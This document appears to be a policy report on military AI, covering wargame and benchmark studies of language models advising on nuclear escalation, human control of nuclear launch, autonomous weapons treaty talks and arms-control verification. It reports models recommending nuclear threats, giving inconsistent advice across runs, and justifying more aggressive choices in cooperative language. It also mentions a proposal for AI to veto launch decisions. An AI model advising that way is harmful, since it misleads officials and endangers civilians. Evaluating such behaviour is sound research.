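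Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing advice in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a game about a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Three models then played the same game by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The models also simulated individual people poorly, since simulated teams of pacifists made much the same choices as teams of "aggressive sociopaths".

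Some teams of simulated experts also received the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. Telling a model to avoid escalation may therefore have little effect if the same prompt ranks another goal higher.

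The largest test of advice from AI models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also sells AI to the US military. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

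All eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation, and Claude never recommended it. But they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues didn't put the questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether people would have recommended fewer threats.

The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again, which is the most worrying result for a government. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might produce very different advice. A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer, since Gemini, the most consistent, also recommended nuclear use most often.

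The country the models advised mattered more than the wording. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect governments' stated policies, since models advising China often cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by four for GPT and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

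An earlier test, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, found a different pattern. Jensen and other colleagues published it in 2025, after testing seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Elbaum and Panter report that the models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about which countries AI favours.

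Multiple-choice questions also exclude some answers a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The alternatives they proposed often combined the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The models' advice in practice would probably be less crude than the benchmark suggests, though not necessarily more peaceful.

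*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time. In the second round this fell to 16 to 33%, about the rate expected from random guessing among the three to six options for each question. Students and models both chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models still explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. An official who read only the explanations might not notice that the advice had become more aggressive.

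Users can make a language model escalate less with simple changes, at least in a game. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48%. Prompting it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57% and ended its nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security are premature.

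That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small model, and the test didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their goals. If fifty words can halve escalation, a hawkish official could presumably increase it by using different ones. The result does support a modest rule that governments using these models should test the exact prompt, ask it several times and show the decision-maker how much the answers vary.

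| Experiment | Models | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat | Led a country |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Simulated a team of advisers |
| Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2 72B | Chose a policy for a country |
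| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Led a country |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Led a country |
| Solopova and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus | Chose actions for a country or organisation |
| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | Recommended an action |

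Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and the newer models may give steadier advice. That needs testing, because greater capability didn't make the earlier models behave more like experts or reliably follow orders.

### Should a person always make the decision to launch?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

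A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into software, but only by thinking of it beforehand. Nobody can foresee every kind of false alarm, and there are no real missile attacks between nuclear powers for a system to learn from. Even tiny error rates are dangerous. A system that checked for an attack every minute and was wrong once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. If it could also launch missiles, its first false alarm might start a nuclear war.

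Some strategists think waiting for a human decision could be dangerous. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles might leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system. This argument is weak for countries with missile submarines at sea, which can retaliate long after an attack, but stronger for a country that could lose all its weapons at once.

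*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests letting AI veto a launch but never start one. That would guard against a reckless leader. It might also weaken deterrence if enemies thought they could trick the software into blocking retaliation.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of nuclear use. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

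### What have the United States and China agreed?

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had said this together. Neither gave up much, since neither was known to want an automatic launch system, but each can now hold the other to the statement.

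The statement covers only the final decision, not the software that detects an attack, assesses how serious it is, selects targets or drafts the president's options. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its forces in a network, which relies on AI to make sense of incoming data, includes linking that network to nuclear command. A president with ten minutes to respond and a screen that reads "attack confirmed, 94% confidence" would be in control by the statement's standard, but might feel that there was nothing left to decide.

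The statement also doesn't define human control, provide a way to verify it or bind later governments. A proposed US law would at least make the principle legally binding on one side.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi took a broader step by agreeing to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the channel extends to military incidents, a government could use it to explain that a drone had attacked because of a software fault. That would help reduce the danger of untested systems interacting, provided the other side believed the explanation.

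The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, since a person could be "involved" by approving each strike or just by switching the system on.

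Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of military AI, and Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It probably won't lead to a wider agreement soon, because Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same week while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

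The word "major" matters most for the risk of accidental war. It would rule out an invasion or missile campaign started by software alone, which neither government is known to want. It could still allow armed patrol drones that return fire automatically, and a clash between two of them might start a larger war.

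## Should a treaty limit autonomous weapons?

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is not legally binding, and either government can drop it. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia oppose one.

### What would a treaty be for?

The Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and a group of seven states lead the push for binding rules. Jurist lists the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

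The moral argument for a treaty is about dignity. A soldier who shoots someone has at least decided that this particular person should die, but nobody makes that decision when a drone attacks whatever matches a stored pattern. Guterres has called such weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, according to a UN text quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). He and Spoljaric warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to the Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

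Dignity is the only argument for a treaty that would still hold if Arkin's careful robots ever existed. But an artillery crew that fires at a map square doesn't choose individuals either, so supporters have to explain why a machine that selects its victims is worse than a shell that kills whoever is there. They can answer that the machine decides whom to kill and whom to spare, and that only another person should make that decision, but this won't persuade anyone who cares only about how many civilians die.

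Unpredictability is a more practical worry. The law of war requires commanders to judge an attack's effects beforehand, which they can't do if they don't know what the weapon will hit. A commander may know that a ten-kilometre square holds only enemy trucks on Monday, but refugees may have arrived by Tuesday. Software that keeps learning after launch makes this worse, because it will have changed since it was tested, however thorough the tests were.

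The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists three parties who could be blamed when a machine kills civilians: the commander who authorised it, the soldier who configured it and the company that wrote the software. Prosecutors of war crimes usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and a commander who reasonably trusted a tested weapon had neither. This gap in accountability already exists, since armies rarely prosecute people for honest mistakes, but machines probably widen it. Investigators can ask an officer why she fired, but they need good records to find out why software did. Brazil and Mexico therefore wanted the rules to require traceability.

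The last argument for a treaty is that autonomous weapons will spread. The 2015 open letter that warned of an arms race also predicted that the weapons would reach the black market and terrorists. A treaty could stop states from making and selling finished weapons. It would do much less to stop groups from putting downloaded software on a hobby drone, so this is the weakest argument, even though the danger is real.

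### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Supporters want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023 Guterres proposed banning those that work without human control and can't comply with the law of war. The ICRC was more specific at a meeting in Geneva in September 2026, where it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

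The most detailed public draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS, the Group of Governmental Experts in which CCW members discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. It covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening in those tasks. It would ban systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't comply with the law for some other reason. It would also forbid the use of a system if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks for all other systems. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time, and should not let it make significant changes to its own mission.

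A ship's missile-defence gun fits this definition, even though its purpose is defensive. At the group's final session in September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and that states had considered wording about a weapon's purpose but not adopted it, according to another United Nations transcript. The treaty would still allow the gun, because it fires only at fast objects close to the ship and the crew can turn it off. A navy would mostly have to write down what it already does and test the gun against false alarms like the one that killed the Tornado's crew.

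A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, homes in on radar signals. Because radars are objects, and usually military ones, both the ICRC and the draft would regulate this weapon rather than ban it. It could still hit an airport's radar, or a mobile radar that the enemy parks beside a clinic after the launch.

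Limits on area and time reduce that danger. A munition that searches a 50-by-50-kilometre square for six hours covers 15,000 square-kilometre-hours, while one that searches a 10-by-10-kilometre square for an hour covers 100. If unexpected civilian radars turn up at the same rate everywhere, the first munition will come across 150 times as many as the second. A smaller, shorter search also makes it more likely that the commander's information is still correct when the weapon strikes.

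The versions differ on a drone that attacks people by sensor profile, such as a warm human shape holding something like a rifle. The ICRC would ban it. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, but a sensor may barely distinguish that soldier from one who is about to shoot. A farmer may carry a rifle too. The draft has no specific ban on such a drone, though one of its recommended measures is to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which would seem to rule out people as targets. An army could reply that it would use the drone only over a trench line with no civilians for miles. That would avoid the risk to the farmer but not to the wounded soldier, and this remaining risk is the best reason to treat this weapon differently from the other two.

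In den Bosch also explained that the definition excludes a drone that chooses among the trucks in a particular convoy picked out by an officer, but includes one that the officer tells to find trucks of a certain type. The definition would therefore leave out the drone in the earlier example that lost its radio link on the way to a truck its crew had chosen, and cover the one that searched a ten-kilometre square by itself.

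### Why the United States objects

The main US argument, made in a 2024 submission to the UN, is that the law of war already supplies the prohibitions and regulations that autonomous weapons need. The United States said that states should spell out how to apply that law. In a paper of 4 November 2026, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it added that autonomous functions can make attacks safer for civilians and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text, which states could update faster than a treaty.

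The evidence on targeting supports the claim about safety no better than the opposite claim. The claim about existing law is stronger, because all three weapons above already have to comply with that law. But a specific limit can be useful even where a general duty already applies. Governments set speed limits even though reckless driving is illegal at any speed, because drivers disagree about what is reckless and a number is easier to check. A limit on how long a munition may search would work the same way.

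States also disagree about what existing law requires of them. Türkiye said in September that it accepted the experts' "must" clauses only to the extent of its own legal obligations, because it hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the detailed rules on protecting civilians. The United States hasn't joined it either. Both countries accept the basic duties as customary law. A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave less room for such disagreements.

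Another objection is that any definition would cover useful defences. The missile-defence gun shows that it would, but this may not matter much, since a definition only decides which weapons the rules apply to. It would be a serious problem if the treaty banned all of those weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that some parties have confused the definitions for political ends, and suggests a basic definition that states could refine for each purpose. In September the United States praised the experts' definition as flexible and clear, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that defining these weapons is impossible.

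The third objection is that a treaty constrains only the states that comply. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the American fear that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in those states. The November paper adds that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratify it. That is true of every treaty, and a voluntary text is weaker still because it binds nobody. Still, the objection has force where breaking the rules would bring a large military advantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Detecting violations is a problem for any agreement.

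How much military capability a country gives up by complying depends largely on what the treaty bans. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take away missile defences, and no army under attack would accept that. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would still let armies automate attacks on missiles, radars and tanks. Even that could seriously weaken Ukraine's defence, because Russian soldiers often advance on foot in small groups and drones are one of the main ways to stop them. On the arguments alone, the two-part proposal with the ICRC's ban on targeting people is the best option, but a country at war could reasonably hesitate to accept it.

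### Where do Russia, China, India and Ukraine stand?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also said that the CCW was the best place to discuss the subject and that raising it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Its most detailed position, a 2022 working paper, would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allow "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself to go beyond what its makers expected. If a weapon must have all five features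 to be banned, adding a stop button makes it acceptable. China could then sign a ban on these terms and keep every weapon an army would sensibly want, including drones that hunt people.

India wants the expert talks to continue and to have enough time. It told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", that rules should not stigmatise a technology, and that nobody should create a second set of rules outside the CCW. It also suggested that states compare how they carry out the principles they have already agreed.

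Ukraine did not speak at that meeting. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". But Ukraine has signed a voluntary declaration on military AI, so it doesn't reject limits altogether. Perhaps it expects to need the weapons and would like everyone to use them lawfully.

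### How the talks reached November 2026

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) traces the campaign to limit autonomous weapons to 2009, when academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A UN human rights expert called for a moratorium in 2013. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject in 2014, and the CCW's group of experts has met every year since 2017. In 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding "code of conduct" instead of a treaty, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

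In 2023 CCW members asked the experts to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group spent 30 days on this over three years. A joint paper from some members, published by the United Nations (2025), called the draft a sufficient basis for completing the group's work, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that were ready to negotiate from it.

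The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, but only after removing a good deal from it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to Brazil, the group weakened the prohibitions and dropped the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It also dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil said was already law. If existing law were clear enough, the objectors should have had no reason to oppose restating it.

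Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. A milder resolution had won 156 votes a year earlier. The United States has moved from support to opposition as the resolutions have become stronger. It voted for the first one, in 2023, which mainly asked for a report.

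The resolution that 163 countries voted for didn't say that the instrument should be binding, so not all of them necessarily want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a smaller count from the middle of the CCW conference in November, and Jurist says that even this includes states that were only open to negotiating. These votes are a good measure of diplomatic opinion, but they aren't binding and give Belgium and Russia equal weight.

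The seven states went into that conference wanting 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, meaning a binding addition to the CCW, in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject proposed finishing by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to that proposal over the week. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the changes are easy to follow:

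| When | The task that states proposed for the experts |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the key words in brackets, which means that states hadn't agreed on them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
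| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority gave way each time because the alternative was no decision. The experts now have until 2028 to write a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them.

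The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, which is a little too strong. Washington had asked for five years and a text that would never be legally binding, but it got two years, and whether the text will bind is undecided. The loss of the words about prohibitions matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", because nothing now obliges the experts to include any prohibitions. The change of verb probably matters less than it seems, since the same diplomats will argue over the same paragraphs.

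### Could the majority leave the CCW?

Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines faced the same difficulty in 1996, when the CCW agreed only to restrict them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 states signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. This shows that a majority can produce a treaty quickly if it doesn't wait for every state to agree, though how well such bans work is a separate question. The General Assembly could also vote to open talks on autonomous weapons.

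Panama has suggested a third route, Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. A minority could then not stop negotiations from starting, but it might still be able to block the final text, because Article 8 says the conference must adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus.

Negotiating outside the current forum has drawbacks. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, and South Korea fears that separate efforts would lead to incoherent rules. Singapore said that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". A treaty among Austria, Brazil and New Zealand would indeed offer no protection against an autonomous weapon built in Russia. But it could affect countries that buy drones, companies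 that export to them, and armies that want to fight alongside members. It could also include the ban on targeting people that was dropped from the discussion because of the need for consensus.

Because of the 2028 deadline, supporters have reason to prepare a treaty outside the CCW now but not yet start negotiating it. If the experts produce a serious text, the CCW is the better place for it because the military powers take part. If they don't, the majority will have lost two years. Until then, a credible threat to negotiate elsewhere may be the only thing that makes the other side compromise.

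### What have voluntary promises changed?

The United States presented its alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most of NATO but not China, Russia or India.

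The declaration has one real advantage over a treaty on autonomous weapons: it covers all military AI, including decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, which such a treaty would leave out. But its promises required little change from the United States, which took them largely from existing Pentagon policy. The first version also included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed later in 2023 omitted it.

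The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Each ended with a voluntary text:

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | About 60 | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026** | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

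The texts became more detailed as support for them fell. The 2026 text sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed it. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to fall behind their rivals.

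It is hard to find a weapon that any army cancelled or redesigned because of these texts. They have probably helped in less visible ways, by getting officers from dozens of countries to compare how they test AI and by giving smaller armies a policy they could copy. But they can't force a government to keep its commitments. The United States, for example, based its 2023 declaration on Pentagon policies that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can now waive.

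## Could limits on military AI be checked, and would rivals keep them?

A limit on military AI protects a state only if its rivals also keep to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while the rule of law would make the United States comply. They say China wants limits because it is behind in AI models and chips. They would rather the United States deny China the technology and build its own as fast as possible.

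### Would China cheat?

The evidence that China would cheat comes mostly from trade, where Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. They add that hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations, a few months after China's premier proposed a world body for AI. Both are good reasons for distrust, but they cite no case of China breaking an arms control treaty.

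Their historical examples are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest, and Moscow seems to have complied best when someone was checking. In the late 1980s it was secretly developing biological weapons, in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. At the same time, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while American inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

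The claim that democracies comply with the laws of war is only partly true. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. The study found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, although democratic institutions made a state somewhat more likely to keep complying. The United States accepted rules in 1930 that protected merchant crews from submarines, but dropped them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

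Democracies may be slower to react to violations in peacetime. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Dodge's employer, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators and keeps complying with agreements long after the violators have stopped doing so. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

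Being behind the United States gives China less reason to accept limits than it might seem, because a limit that both sides kept would stop China from catching up. China would gain only if it could cheat unnoticed while the United States complied. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe thought that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up. Dodge and Hochberg expect the opposite.

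Much therefore depends on whether anyone would notice cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's best argument is that the verification requirement is "impossible to meet with AI", because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article, from ideas in a conversation with one of them.

### When has arms control worked?

Lamberth and Scharre think the success of a limit on a weapon depends on how desirable and feasible the limit is. It is desirable if the weapon has little military value compared with its horribleness, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of starting wars. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it, states can check each other's compliance and only a few countries need to agree. Whether the limit is legally binding matters little compared with the fear that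 an enemy will respond in kind.

Blinding lasers were an easy case for arms control. States banned them in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them, and the ban has held. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, so states didn't have to predict how the technology would develop.

The rules on submarine warfare failed because obeying them made submarines nearly useless, even though the rules were clear and everyone could see violations. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine was supposed to surface, warn the ship and get its crew to safety. Germany tried to do this early in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could destroy a submarine on the surface.

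The ban on biological weapons is harder to judge. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success, and states have rarely used these weapons. But the 1972 convention has no inspections, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people before a scientist defected in 1989 and described it to the West in detail.

The 1997 landmine ban also lacks formal inspections, though members must report on destroying their stocks. Most countries could manage without mines, and most members have complied. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, fearing a Russian attack, decided that mines had become too valuable to give up and gave notice that they would leave the treaty rather than violate it.

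| | Military value | Could others see a violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinding lasers** | Low | Yes, once an army used them | The ban has held |
| **Submarine rules** | High | Yes | Collapsed in both world wars |
| **Biological weapons** | Doubtful, though Moscow wanted them | Not while a state was developing them | Rare use, secret development |
| **Landmines** | Modest, but higher near Russia | Mostly after an army laid them | Most members complied, and five left openly |

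A ban on automated nuclear launch would be easier to keep, like the ban on blinding lasers, because most nuclear powers could easily give it up. Limits on AI-guided drones would be harder to keep, as limits on submarine warfare were. If a person had to control the drone until impact, it would be useless whenever jamming cut the link.

Rules can also collapse by accident. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. Software that misidentifies a target could end restraint in the same way, even if both governments meant to comply.

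### Why don't states just let inspectors in?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a model of two bargaining states to show that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states make so few arms control agreements. If inspections had no other effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible. The inspections would never have to be perfect, because a state that gains from the deal has something to lose, and a good chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating.

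Inspectors checking for cheating can also learn military secrets. Suppose they need access to 60% of a country's military bases to catch cheating reliably, but access to more than 40% would show its enemy how to win a war. No level of access would satisfy both sides. If 40% were enough to catch cheating and the danger began at 60%, any level in between would work.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein no longer had weapons of mass destruction but obstructed inspectors because he believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed its weakness. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

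The risk that inspections will expose military secrets is probably greater for AI. To confirm that a drone won't attack people, an inspector would have to test its image recognition, and would learn which camouflage defeats it. The records of a targeting system like Maven would reveal what its sensors detect and miss. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be riskier for secretive states, because in open states the press has already published much of what inspectors would learn. China may therefore refuse inspections that the United States would accept, even if it has no plan to cheat.

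Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. For each of 24 technologies, they examined whether outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and businesses use it.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: many ways to check | Warships: states check mostly from outside |
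| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept close inspection | AI, cyber weapons, satellites: a "dead zone" |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States tolerate this because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks and aircraft. But an inspector who examined a country's military AI might learn about its tanks, aircraft, supplies and spies. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

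That argument is convincing for a general limit on military AI but too pessimistic about narrower ones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states once regulated particular uses of chemistry and the combustion engine, which were also widely used. A cap on the size of every training run would avoid having to tell military runs from civilian ones, though it would burden businesses that have nothing to do with war.

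Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they own. For example, states could agree that armed uncrewed boats must stay at least a kilometre from other ships, and anyone with radar could check. But nobody could respond to a violation until a boat had already come too close. Such a rule also wouldn't work for software inside a nuclear command centre, because no outsider could see what it did.

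States that distrust each other can still reach agreements. In a later book, Vaynman finds that states expecting deception sometimes took a calculated risk and signed agreements with intensive verification, especially when domestic politics made their rival's future behaviour uncertain.

### When does cheating pay?

A simple formula shows how good verification needs to be. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* the loss to a state if others catch it cheating, and *G* its gain if they don't. A state that cares only about these costs and benefits complies when

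*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes this condition from a 1996 textbook on verification. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, *p* must exceed 10/40, or one quarter. At exactly one quarter, the expected loss and the expected gain are both 7.5.

If the loss falls to 5 because other governments only protest, *p* must exceed two-thirds. If the loss stays at 30 but the gain rises to 90, *p* must exceed three-quarters. A state that expects AI to win it a war or give it permanent dominance will therefore risk cheating under inspections that would easily deter it from a minor violation.

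The formula assumes that a state loses what it gained by cheating if it is caught. Germany kept the weapons it built in violation of Versailles, so even the certainty of being caught didn't deter it. Dodge and Hochberg's history shows that a treaty needs a planned response to violations as well as inspectors. The response could be sanctions, or the other side could stop complying too.

Combining detection methods raises *p* for AI. Three methods that each have a 10% chance of catching a violation have a 27% chance together if they fail independently, which is above one quarter. Time also raises *p*. A 10% chance each year becomes 41% over five years, so a project that takes years is riskier to hide than a software change that takes an afternoon.

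A secret project is also more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it, a project of 20 people has about a 10% chance of exposure in a year, and a project of 200 has about a 63% chance. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on leaks. Its staff kept the secret for years because they were loyal, frightened or unaware of its full purpose, and a Chinese military project might be just as hard to penetrate.

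### What could inspectors check?

| | How they would check | Does the method exist today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A weapon's visible features** | Satellites, photographs, visits | Yes | Can't show what the software does |
| **Test records and logs** | Read them and compare them with the weapon | Partly | The owner can alter records or software |
| **Large data centres** | Satellites, power data, intelligence | Yes, for the largest | Can't show what the chips are doing |
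| **Chips** | Count them and track new ones from the factory | Partly, with no international system | Millions are already in use |
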